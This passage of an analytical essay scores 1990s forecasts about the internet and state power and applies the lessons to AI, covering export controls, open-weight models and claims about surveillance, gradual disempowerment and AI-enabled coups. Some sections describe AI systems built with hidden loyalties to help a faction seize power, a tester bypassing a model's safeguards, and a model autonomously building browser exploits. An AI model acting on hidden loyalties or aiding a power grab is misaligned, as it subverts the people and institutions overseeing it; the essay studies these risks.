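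|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 24 | ±20 points |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 15 | ±25 points |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.6 | ±32 points |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6 | ±40 points |

Nobody can measure r, the correlation between forecasts from the same book, from this set because only one book supplied more than one forecast. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations among students who share a class are between 0 and 0.20. Nine deductions from one theory are probably more alike than nine students, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess.

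Even these margins are rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the usual formula gives margins too narrow for small samples, and recommended alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 7 hits in 24, the Wilson interval runs from 15% to 49% if the forecasts are independent, and from about 10% to 60% if r is 0.5.

The results for particular ways of reasoning depend on even fewer forecasts. Both forecasts that relied on intermediaries were right, but the Wilson interval for their hit rate runs from 34% to 100%, so they are weak evidence of how often such reasoning works. The usual formula is unsuitable here because it would give a perfect score a margin of error of zero. The evidence against arguing from technical possibility is stronger. None of the ten forecasts based on it was right, which suggests a true hit rate of at most 28%, or 38% after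 allowing for the four that came from one book.

Forecasts by different authors can also depend on the same outcome. May, Eric Hughes, Milton Friedman, and Davidson and Rees-Mogg all made forecasts that required some form of private electronic cash to become everyday money. That did not happen, so they all lost marks.

One correct guess can also produce several successful forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster who guesses the winner of an election and derives all her other predictions from that guess. Half the time she will look brilliant. Someone who guessed in the 1990s that governments would keep control of the internet could have derived the successful forecasts of Goldsmith, Lessig, Keohane and Nye, and the OECD. These writers had better reasons than a guess, but we can't show that from their scores alone.

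Opposed forecasts, such as Barlow's and Goldsmith's, are linked too, because one of them was almost certain to be right. The formula 1 + 3r leaves out all these links between authors.

No formula can correct for picking the forecasts by hand. A margin of error measures chance variation in random sampling. A hundred hand-picked forecasts would have a narrower margin but could be just as unrepresentative.

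### A single run of history

People who know how something turned out tend to think they saw it coming. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of different outcomes of Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A grader in the 2020s may similarly feel that Goldsmith's forecast was obvious and Barlow's was foolish.

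Tetlock and colleagues think the deepest shortcoming of their study is that they could observe only one run of history. No nuclear war occurred between 1997 and 2022, but we cannot tell from that how likely one was. If the risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of no war in those 25 years. The specialists on nuclear weapons had thought war less likely than the other forecasters did, and got better Brier scores, 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have looked like the worse forecasters, scoring 0.85 against 0.73.

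The attacks of September 2001 are the most obvious chance event in the history of surveillance. Within weeks, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Without the attacks, Edward Snowden might have had much less government surveillance to disclose. The forecasts by Lessig, Baker and Brin would probably still get the same scores, because companies had their own reasons to collect data and cameras were already spreading.

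The timing of the September 11 attacks may have mattered more for May's forecast. Two days after them, Senator Judd Gregg called for a requirement that encryption products give the government access, but he dropped the idea within weeks. By then American companies had been exporting strong encryption freely for more than a year. If the attacks had come in 1997, when FBI director Louis Freeh was asking Congress for a similar rule, Congress might well have passed it. May's forecast about private communication would then have been less accurate.

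China's choices affected more of the scores. If its growth had stalled in the late 1990s, incomes across countries would have converged much less. Davidson and Rees-Mogg's forecast about incomes would probably have scored 0 instead of 1, and so would "The Long Boom". If China had let money and information cross its borders freely, Wriston would have looked more perceptive. Barlow would still have scored 0, because he named six other countries that kept enforcing their laws.

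Some conclusions hold even if history could have gone differently. Barlow said governments had no means of enforcement that internet users needed to fear. One country that enforces its laws online is enough to refute him. But one correct forecast by Goldsmith doesn't prove that governments will always find a company to put pressure on.

Forecasts are harder to grade when the event almost happened. The marking rules give a 1 to some forecasts that came true late, but no credit for events that nearly occurred. The best approach is to keep that rule and check whether the mark would change if the event had happened. Tetlock and colleagues did this with secession. They rescored their forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had become independent, and found that specialists still did no better than others. Davidson and Rees-Mogg's forecast that very large states would fail would still get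 a 0 if all three had seceded, because that would not have broken up China, the United States or the European Union.

Graders need to limit which alternative outcomes they consider, because an imaginative author can always find a way he was nearly right. Tetlock and colleagues asked other researchers which countries might plausibly have become, or not become, declared nuclear powers. Only Iran passed their threshold. Graders should apply the same test to successful forecasts. Donald Trump won the 2016 election by about 78,000 votes across three states. Had he lost, *The Sovereign Individual* would have seemed less prophetic about nationalism, though the forecast would probably still have earned its score of 1 from events in Europe.

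### Forecasts that change what they describe

A published forecast can affect its own outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on the problem, gives two examples. People watch what a website predicts they will like, which helps the prediction come true, and drivers avoid a road where they expect a traffic jam, which helps prevent it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made accurate economic forecasting impossible in general.

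In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Suppose a country will lose 60% of its tax revenue if nobody acts, and the government prevents one percentage point of loss for each point in the published forecast. If a forecaster publishes 60%, the government prevents the whole loss. If she publishes 30%, it prevents 30 points and loses the other 30, as forecast. Such a forecast always exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the number published. But the government would learn more from the inaccurate forecast of 60%, because that is the loss it would suffer if it did nothing.

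A forecast may fail because officials heeded it as a warning. The OECD's 1998 report on harmful tax competition has some claim to this defence, because governments later carried out much of its plan for exchanging information. A grader should accept the defence only with evidence that officials acted because of the warning. Davidson and Rees-Mogg have no such evidence for their tax forecasts. Employers were withholding income tax decades before their book came out, and the American case against UBS owed much to an employee who told investigators how the bank worked. Freeh can't use the defence either, because Congress refused to pass the law he wanted and encryption still did not devastate police work.

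People who believe a forecast sometimes try to make it come true. The Cypherpunks predicted electronic cash and helped to create it. Bitcoin's inventor announced it on a cryptography mailing list, and the first person to receive a payment in it was Hal Finney, a Cypherpunk who had run an early anonymous remailer. Such efforts do not always succeed. Peter Thiel wrote in 2009 that PayPal's founders had wanted a new world currency free from government control, but PayPal became a regulated company that checks its customers' identities and reports American sellers' income to the tax office.

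When a forecast helps to bring about its own outcome, even perfect calibration is weak evidence of foresight. Suppose a ratings agency gives each of fifty firms a 50% chance of failing. Lenders respond by charging them all the same high interest rate, and half of them fail. The ratings were perfectly calibrated, but they helped create the risk they predicted and did not distinguish the firms that failed from those that survived. Perdomo (2025) proves more generally, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that forecasts that shape events can match the outcomes perfectly on average and still explain none of the differences between them.

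Gane and Burrows apply a similar idea to *The Sovereign Individual*, which they read as a programme. They call the book a "hyperstition", the philosopher Nick Land's term for a fiction that helps make itself real. For instance, the idea of cyberspace came from fiction and attracted the investment that turned it into an industry. Their main example of a reader acting on the book is Thiel, whose data company, Palantir, has contracts with Britain's health service and the American immigration authorities.

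The article acknowledges the limits of this argument, describing its method as "affinity-tracing rather than causal demonstration". It documents shared ideas and outcomes consistent with them, but doesn't show that the ideas caused the outcomes. The book may be only a symptom of attitudes that Silicon Valley already had. Yet the article also says that the book has "demonstrably shaped the choices" of its most important readers, which is more than this method can support.

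Palantir also fits the book's forecasts badly, because Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected large states to weaken and Palantir sells them better tools for managing people. Gane and Burrows reply that the movement opposes democratic control over government, not government itself. That may describe Thiel's politics well, but it doesn't make the forecast that states would run out of money any more accurate. To show that the book changed history, a researcher would need evidence about particular decisions, such as letters or investment memos that cite it, and a comparison with similar investors who never read it.

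### What would be stronger evidence

A random sample from the Elon database would remove the bias of hand-picking, but it would still depend on which forecasts got into the collection. Tetlock and colleagues say no one knows how to define the full set of questions a fair test should draw from. They suggest that people who disagree about whether forecasting works choose hard but fair questions for each other, so that their biases offset.

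Blind marking would reduce the effects of hindsight and the forecasters' reputations. One researcher could extract the claims and choose the indicators. A second could find out what happened to tax revenue or encryption without knowing what anyone had predicted, and a third could compare the claims with the outcomes, with the forecasters' names removed. The researchers should publish their rules beforehand, although this does not guarantee good rules. The study that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Bryce registered its plan in advance, but treated every forecast as a prediction of the year something would first happen. This led to some strange judgements, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

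More forecasts about the internet would help less than forecasts about other technologies. If forecasts fall into groups of equal size m, and any two in the same group have correlation r, the design effect is 1 + r(m − 1). Suppose r is only 0.1 for forecasts about the same technology. A thousand forecasts about the internet would then have a design effect of about 101 and be worth roughly 10 independent ones. If researchers spread the thousand evenly over ten technologies with unrelated histories, the design effect would be 10.9 and the set would be worth about 92. Ithiel de Sola Pool's 186 predictions about the telephone would be a good place to start, followed by forecasts about railways, radio and nuclear power.

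## How AI differs from the 1990s internet

Goldsmith was right because governments could reach the companies that internet users depended on, while May was right about encrypted messages because two people could exchange them with little outside help. AI is more like one case or the other depending on whether someone is building a model, copying one or running it on a large scale.

### Cost of entry

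In the 1990s, a personal computer and a phone line were nearly all the equipment anyone needed to publish a website or encrypt a message. Roughly 40% of American homes had a personal computer in 1997, according to TIME. A leading AI model is far more expensive to build. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) expect the largest cloud companies to spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

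Running somebody else's model is cheaper than training one, but often still costs more than a household can afford. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download and run them. The strongest of these open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 1.5 terabytes, about ninety times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. A business can buy a server with that much memory for several hundred thousand dollars, but a present-day Cypherpunk working at home would have to settle for a smaller and weaker model.

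### Companies a state can press

AI depends on far fewer companies than the internet did in the 1990s, when thousands of providers connected people to the network. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. The chips are also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

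Data centres also need a lot of electricity. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) includes the power grid, chips and government-backed cloud services among the things a state can cut off. It cites a forecast that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than twice what they used when the forecast came out. Nobody can hide a building that uses as much power as a city, whereas May's remailers could run on a computer in someone's bedroom.

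This concentration helps some states much more than others. Germany, France and Brazil could pressure internet companies that had staff or customers there. They can do the same to AI companies, but only the United States can cut off worldwide access to most of the leading models.

On the evening of Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. CompuServe had similarly blocked discussion groups worldwide in 1995 because it couldn't block them in Germany alone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.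 He also doubts that using a model on a company's own servers counts as an export. No court had considered that question when Anthropic complied.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. By late June the government was choosing which companies could use the models, and OpenAI had agreed to let officials screen users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

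### Copying across borders

An order like this works only on a closed model, which stays on its developer's computers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. The weights can then cross a border as easily as 1990s encryption software did.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight model and looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Since 2024 the lag at release has mostly been between two and six months. Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have made similar comparisons, some of them on cybersecurity alone. The results for cybersecurity come from Barry, in *Open-weight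 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3, 2026 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 175 days at release, 177 days by December 3, 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General | The most capable since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
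| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

These figures understate the distance to the best models in existence, because developers may reach a given score privately before they release anything.

A model that is months behind can still do serious damage. When developers fix a flaw, they often publish the fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI's researchers gave this task to GLM-5.3 in an isolated test. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model, without human help, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. If the lag stays at about half a year, a government that restricts closed models to keep a dangerous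 ability out of foreign hands gains about that much time to prepare.

### Usefulness to the state

In the 1990s the American government was giving up its part of the internet. President Clinton argued for privatising it to encourage competition and create jobs, as TIME recounts. Only later did governments discover how much they could learn about their citizens from the network. Today governments already want AI for surveillance, weapons and office work, so they have more reason to control it than to leave it to the market.

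*AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) describes a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the ability to monitor officials was an important cause of the American federal bureaucracy's growth between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different parts of the country at different times, so the economists could compare places before and after politicians could easily check on officials there. AI could make monitoring easier again because it can read every file in an office.

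But a government that uses a private company's model also depends on the company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

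The September ruling lets the Pentagon punish a supplier that insists on conditions, but it does not give the Pentagon access to Anthropic's models without those conditions. To get models without such conditions, the military has to find a more willing company or build its own.

### Speed

About 50 million Americans were online by 2000, five years after the government handed over the internet's backbone to private companies. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had more than 100 million users in 2023. The amount of computing power the world adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

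Governments can also act faster than they did against Swiss banks or online marketplaces. The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days after Fable 5's launch, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, a critical account by an American think tank. Writing lasting rules takes longer. On June 2 President Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licences for AI models and asked agencies to design a voluntary review system by August 1. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the Commerce Department turned to export controls only ten days after that order. In October the administration still had not published the voluntary system, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

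The 1990s forecasters who expected states to adapt were right partly because states had a long time to do it. Governments spent about twenty years learning to tax online trade and to find money in foreign banks, and they lost revenue in the meantime without collapsing. If AI changes an economy or an army within three or four years, that record will be less reassuring.

### Officials, soldiers and police

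The internet gave governments better ways to send orders and collect information, but they still needed people to carry out the orders, and people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Smaller refusals also restrain governments, such as when a clerk leaks a document or police officers stay home.

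AI could remove part of this restraint by doing the work itself. This would sometimes help people trying to overthrow the government, since they too would need fewer accomplices. None of the twenty-four forecasts included this possibility. Rifkin expected machines to replace workers, but he wrote about jobs and wages, not about whether a ruler could do without an army's consent.

AI also undermines the claim in *The Sovereign Individual* that computers make large-scale force less profitable. If a government with enough chips could run a tax office or a fleet of armed drones with few staff, the book's theory would predict larger and stronger states.

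For now AI cannot replace most officials. Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs by giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The answer was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Replacing police officers would also require robots that can make an arrest.

Even with capable AI officials, a government would still depend on somebody. If a ministry replaced ten thousand clerks with one company's model, it would no longer risk the clerks refusing an order, but it would depend on the company instead. Goldsmith's question about who has to cooperate would still be the right one to ask, though the answer would include fewer people and a handful of companies would matter much more.

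### The case that AI is easier to control

A copied model does nothing until someone runs it, and running a million copies at once takes an enormous number of chips, which can't be copied like files. A government that controls the supply of chips can therefore limit how much work its rivals get out of AI, even if they have downloaded the best open-weight model. Governments in the 1990s could not limit encryption this way, because any home computer could run it.

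The United States tightened this control in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires data centres to have a licence for such chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned businesses. It is meant to stop companies from using third countries to get around the existing limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

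Forecasters in the 1990s underestimated the power of governments, even though they could then act only through banks and internet providers. AI chips give governments more control, because a customer who loses access to chips cannot get around this by switching payment services or using a VPN.

Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that three years of limits on chip sales did not hold China back, and that Chinese models came closer to American ones in that time. The objection is serious, but the limits had a large gap because Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. The November rule is a better test, but its effect on Chinese models will take time to show.

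### The case that AI will spread anyway

The case that AI will spread relies on the short lag before a downloadable model can do what a closed model does today. That lag will probably be under a year, and no government can recall the file once it is released. Restrictions may even speed up the spread by making customers see American companies as unreliable suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after the June order, and that a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model it had built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free from "the risk of export controls". Models take longer than a day to build, so the order probably affected the advertising more than the releases.

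They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models and compare prices, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of all AI use. But governments are choosing Chinese models too, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have both built national models on Alibaba's.

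The weak point in this argument is that open-weight models come from a few large companies, which can stop publishing them. May's encryption did not depend on a regular supply of new versions from such companies. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and China already requires a security assessment before a company offers an AI service to the public. More than 700 models had gone through the filing process by the end of 2025. If the Chinese government decided that publishing weights was dangerous, or that its companies should charge for their best work, existing copies would still circulate but better models would arrive much more slowly.

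Forecasters in the 1990s were right that encryption would spread, but those who concluded that governments would lose their hold on private dealings were wrong. AI could likewise spread without any loss of state power. The June order and the Firefox experiment suggest that governments have little control over what one skilled person can do with a months-old model, but a great deal over who can run AI on the scale of an army or a civil service. They would lose that control over large-scale use if a model good enough to run a ministry needed only a few ordinary computers.

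### Other historical comparisons

The internet is only one of the technologies that people compare with AI, and the others lead to different forecasts.

| Comparison | Forecast for AI and the state | Main difference from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | A long period of disorder, then stronger states | Spread over generations |
| Railways and telegraph | Larger and more centralised bureaucracies | Helped officials without replacing them |
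| Nuclear technology | A few states keep control by guarding materials | Nobody can download uranium |
| 1990s encryption | Export controls fail once foreigners offer the same product | Ran on any home computer |

The Foundation for American Innovation argues for comparing AI to the printing press. Around the time the press spread, Europe's small kingdoms and principalities merged into states with professional tax collectors and large armies, which fought one another until the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Davidson and Rees-Mogg took their comparison with gunpowder and the Church from much the same period, but used it to predict that states would break up. Because this period can support opposite forecasts, it is a poor guide to how AI will affect state power.

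The nuclear comparison has a better record. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Control worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are made in large plants that inspectors and satellites can find. AI chips also come from a few large plants. Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the comparison because hundreds of millions of people and businesses already rely on AI services, so nobody can cut off access without doing great harm. They are right about models, but their argument is weaker against controls on chips, which most users never handle.

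Encryption is a closer parallel for the models themselves. The Atlantic Council notes that the bureau that sent the letter to Anthropic has controlled encryption exports for decades. The United States relaxed those controls in 2000, partly under pressure from its software companies. In 2026 the government restored access to Fable 5 in less than three weeks. Rozenshtein had expected the government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry.

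Nuclear technology is the most useful comparison for forecasting controls on chips, and encryption is the most useful for forecasting controls on models. Neither comparison helps much in judging what happens when AI can do a soldier's or a tax inspector's job.

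## Testing current claims about AI and political order

Nobody can score most current claims about AI and state power yet, because they concern the future or give no date. But a reader can compare the steps of each argument with 1990s forecasts that reasoned in the same way. The record is small, so an argument's resemblance to a failed forecast is a reason to doubt it but does not refute it.

### Thiel on AI and cryptocurrency

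In his 2020 preface to Davidson and Rees-Mogg, Peter Thiel starts from economists' calculation problem. Central planners cannot gather everything that buyers and sellers know about what they want and what things cost to make, whereas market prices bring that knowledge together. Thiel thinks AI could in theory solve this problem for a government, while strong cryptography would let people deal with one another without a government. He therefore places the two technologies at opposite "poles".

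Both halves of the argument infer a political result from what a technology makes possible. Ten of the 1990s forecasts relied mainly on that reasoning, and none was right. Events have already partly tested the cryptocurrency half. Private money has not displaced national currencies, and many crypto exchanges now collect their customers' details for tax offices. The 1990s forecasts cannot be used to test the AI half, because no forecaster in the set relied on a computer replacing prices.

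Gane and Burrows reply that Thiel's investments do not follow his own division, since he has made a lot of money from AI. They read the slogan as provocation more than analysis. Their point about his investments is fair, but an investor can profit from a technology and still be right that it centralises power.

Windows on Theory's blog post *All Watched Over* (2026), by someone who works on AI safety, accepts that AI improves with more computing power, data and electricity, which favours a few rich owners. It compares today's systems to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, to which hobbyists responded by building personal computers. But it argues that the size of the machines does not determine who governs them, because legislators and institutions still have choices to make.

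Thiel partly agrees. He concedes in his preface that the future may lie between the poles, and in the talk that Mind Matters transcribed he suggested that there might be a shift back towards decentralisation and privacy. With those qualifications the claim cannot be graded, because almost any outcome would fit it.

### Hammond on surveillance or breakdown

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, began a series of essays in 2023 by imagining cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to being seen, line their walls with material that blocks the glasses, or have the state inspect everyone's glasses. An agreement not to wear them would not last, because each person would gain by wearing a pair, whatever others did.

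Hammond thinks AI resembles these glasses because it can extract information from signals that used to reveal little, such as the way someone walks or the sound of typing. Most people will not misuse it, but the few who do can change the rules for everybody, as a handful of terrorists did for airport security after 2001. He therefore sees liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between a state that watches everyone and a breakdown in which private enclaves do their own screening.

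Hammond's second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation borrows Ronald Coase's theory of why companies exist and applies it to governments, which in Hammond's view do the things that would cost too much to arrange privately. AI reduces the cost of bargaining and of monitoring people, so it could make governments larger or smaller. Hammond expects liberal governments, including that of the United States, to weaken relative to the rest of society, because constitutions forbid them the most intrusive monitoring and private companies adopt AI faster.

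Davidson and Rees-Mogg also relied on Coase when they forecast that piecework would replace steady jobs, and they scored 0 because they overlooked that computers made employees cheaper to manage. Hammond avoids that mistake by considering both effects, but his reason for expecting weaker governments looks doubtful because private monitoring can make a state stronger. After the 1990s, companies collected records that Americans would hardly have let their government collect, and the government then got them from the companies.

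Hammond offers ride-hailing as a small example of the change he expects. Taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and he says this moved control of the market from a public commission to competing platforms. But the city's taxi commission licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city took back some of the control it had lost by capping the number of ride-hailing cars and setting minimum pay for drivers.

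Hammond is unusual in giving dates. In the third essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, he predicts that synthetic material will make up most of the internet's content by about 2027, and that economic growth will already be above 5% when general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. After 2040, the United States would be a failed state apart from an "archipelago" of small jurisdictions. This last prediction closely resembles the forecast that very large states would fail by 2025, which scored 0.

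Hammond could reply that his scenario openly assumes the American government changes little or not at all, and that he calls it informed speculation for planning. In the same scenario, countries with more public trust reform their civil services, and in a later interview with the research group Forethought, he discussed Estonia's digital government as a model. Walter Wriston and The Economist assumed a passive state without saying so, which makes Hammond's version easier to check. Still, the American breakdown he describes is only as likely as his assumption that the government will barely change.

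The record of 1990s forecasts cannot test whether AI will let a few people do so much harm that every shop and park needs screening. The outcome depends on whether defences spread as quickly as the means of attack.

### Bullock, Hammond and Krier on the narrow corridor

Hammond later developed the argument in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025). The paper builds on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society balance each other. A state that is too weak cannot keep order or protect rights, and nobody can restrain one that is too strong. New technology can push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

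The paper considers AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work. Officials could use it to watch people more closely, and people could use it to hide what they do, for example behind invented identities or complicated financial structures. The paper describes this as a "legibility arms race".

Cheap monitoring could also change a law's effect without any amendment. In 2022 Tesla recalled driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police can overlook a driver who does this, but the regulator could see that the software did it routinely. Strict enforcement of every such law could be oppressive, though the paper suggests it might also push legislators to fix bad laws.

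Bullock and colleagues describe two possible outcomes and say the result depends on how well institutions adapt, but they do not predict how well institutions will adapt. Lawrence Lessig also described two possible outcomes, and his forecast earned a 2 because he said that commerce would decide which way the internet went.

The 1990s record can make claims about this arms race between people and governments more specific, because it covers an earlier round. People can keep the content of their messages private because encrypting it takes little help, but governments can still mostly track income because an employer, bank or platform can report it. For each activity that AI might hide, a forecaster can ask whether it depends on a third party that could report it.

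These authors already accept that states will adapt. They point out that democracies answered the mass movements of the industrial age with social security and collective bargaining. *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock's shorter version from Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that computers helped states watch people and helped others undermine states, so governments had to adjust. Evidence from a slower technology cannot settle whether governments can adjust fast enough to AI.

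A test would also require measuring the corridor. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to score the strength of state and society in different countries over time. Colombia in 2019 scores about 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends at about 3.2 for both. With such scores, a forecaster could predict that a named country will leave the corridor by 2035. The results largely match Acemoglu and Robinson's judgements, but their book was probably in the models' training data, so the match is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. The paper also wrongly places Mobutu's rule in Congo before independence in 1960, when in fact he seized power in 1965.

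### Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they depend on people. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and companies need workers and customers.

If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, competition will push companies and states to use it, and they will need people less. Governments and markets could then gradually stop doing what people want, even if every AI system follows its instructions and nobody plots. In the worst case, people could no longer afford food or influence any important decision.

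The paper compares this future to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, need little tax from their citizens and tend to give them less say in government. Norway complicates the comparison because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Losing dependence on taxpayers may do less damage to an established democracy than to a country that has never been democratic.

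Kulveit and colleagues ask whom the state depends on, and Jack Goldsmith forecast well by asking that kind of question. But their argument also requires machines to replace most human work, and Jeremy Rifkin's forecast that this would happen scored 0. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may be able to do the complex ones too. Because of this difference, Rifkin's failed forecast weakens this part of their argument but doesn't refute it.

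They also respond to those who expect governments to step in. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on their work. The policy would solve an economic problem by making everyone rely on the state's goodwill. We cannot test this step against the 1990s record, because no large rich country has since stopped needing its people's labour.

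*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. People losing their incomes might instead elect politicians who stop AI from improving. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion against such measures. The evidence from the 1990s forecasts is mixed. Voters who had lost out did turn to nationalists, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg forecast, but the attack on technology they also forecast mostly did not happen.

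The paper proposes several indicators, including labour's share of the economy, the share of large corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. It does not attach dates or thresholds to them, so they are not forecasts.

### Tom Davidson and colleagues on coups

A loss of control could also be sudden and deliberate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. (This is Tom Davidson, not James Dale Davidson, who wrote *The Sovereign Individual*.) *AI-enabled coups* starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to help.

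Forethought, which published the report, lists three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone who helps build a system could give it a loyalty hidden from its users. Or a few insiders could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Forethought considers heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and thinks a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

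This is Goldsmith's question about who has to cooperate, applied to seizing power. Both 1990s forecasts that relied on such reasoning were right, though two successes are weak evidence. They are a reason to ask the question, but they cannot confirm the answer, because computers in the 1990s could not replace soldiers. The 1990s forecasters often overlooked someone who was still necessary, such as the person who exchanges electronic cash for dollars. A plotter with loyal AI would still need electricity, chips and people to repair the machines.

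Davidson and colleagues allow that governments may act. They want AI developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the strongest systems with several parties, and they want governments to buy critical AI from more than one supplier. Each measure would increase the number of people a plotter needs. But the people who would have to adopt these measures include those Davidson and colleagues consider most likely to attempt a coup.

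The claim that a coup "could" happen can't be graded, and adding a probability would not help much. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a coup would be 90% (0.99¹⁰), and if it were 0.1%, the chance would be 99%. Ten years without a coup would therefore barely distinguish the two estimates. A forecaster could learn more by predicting the steps that would come before a coup, such as a major army letting AI command armed units without human approval by 2032.

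### Narayanan and Kapoor on a normal technology

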